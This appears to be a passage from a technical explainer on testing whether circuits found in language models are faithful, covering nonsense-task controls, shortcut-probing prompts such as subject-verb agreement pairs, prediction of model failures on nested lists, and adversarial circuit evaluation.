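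The faithfulness formula won't work for this comparison because the intact model has no systematic preference for the nonsense answers, so the denominator is close to zero. The researcher can instead compare how many features each task needs to reach the same logit difference or the same loss. The control tests whether the search can produce a behaviour the intact model lacks, not whether individual features are meaningful. A low nonsense score wouldn't validate every feature in the real circuit, and the nonsense circuit can contain genuine features for singular and plural that are connected to the wrong words.

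New kinds of prompts test the mechanism more directly, if the researcher can think of a likely shortcut. For example, if every training prompt paired a singular subject with a plural second noun, or the reverse, a circuit could use only the second noun and choose the opposite verb form. Pairs such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars" already guard against this, because the second noun stays the same while the correct verb changes. New prompts should be ones the intact model answers correctly, or at least consistently, because a faithful circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes.

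Correctly predicting a model's mistake is stronger evidence that the model relies on a circuit than a high score on familiar prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a circuit that tracks how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. Longer lists should dilute that average. The researchers gave the unpruned model longer nested lists, and it failed as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability had the same weakness.

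When no shortcut is obvious, a researcher can search for the prompts on which the circuit and the model differ most. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) does this by running the circuit on one prompt and taking the values of everything outside it from another. In one of the worst cases for a task on Python documentation, the model correctly continued with the argument name "node", but the circuit gave a higher score to "file", which appeared only in the other prompt. The circuit was evidently missing something that normally tracks the right argument. An average over prompts can hide such failures. But the search covers only the prompts supplied, so it can't find a shortcut that works on all of them.

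To check whether a kept feature has changed role, researchers can compare how strongly it activates in the circuit and in the intact model on each prompt. A feature that is active on plural subjects in the intact model should still be active on them, and not on singular ones, when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Its activation may fall somewhat because some of its inputs are missing, so the pattern across prompts is more informative than the exact values.

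This comparison can give misleading results in both directions. A late feature that the model relies on may stop activating because the ablation removed error terms that contribute to its input. A feature can also keep its usual activation pattern while later layers use it differently, for example if a head that normally selects one token now attends to all of them. Checking attention patterns and the effect of ablating each feature in both versions of the model would help detect the second problem.
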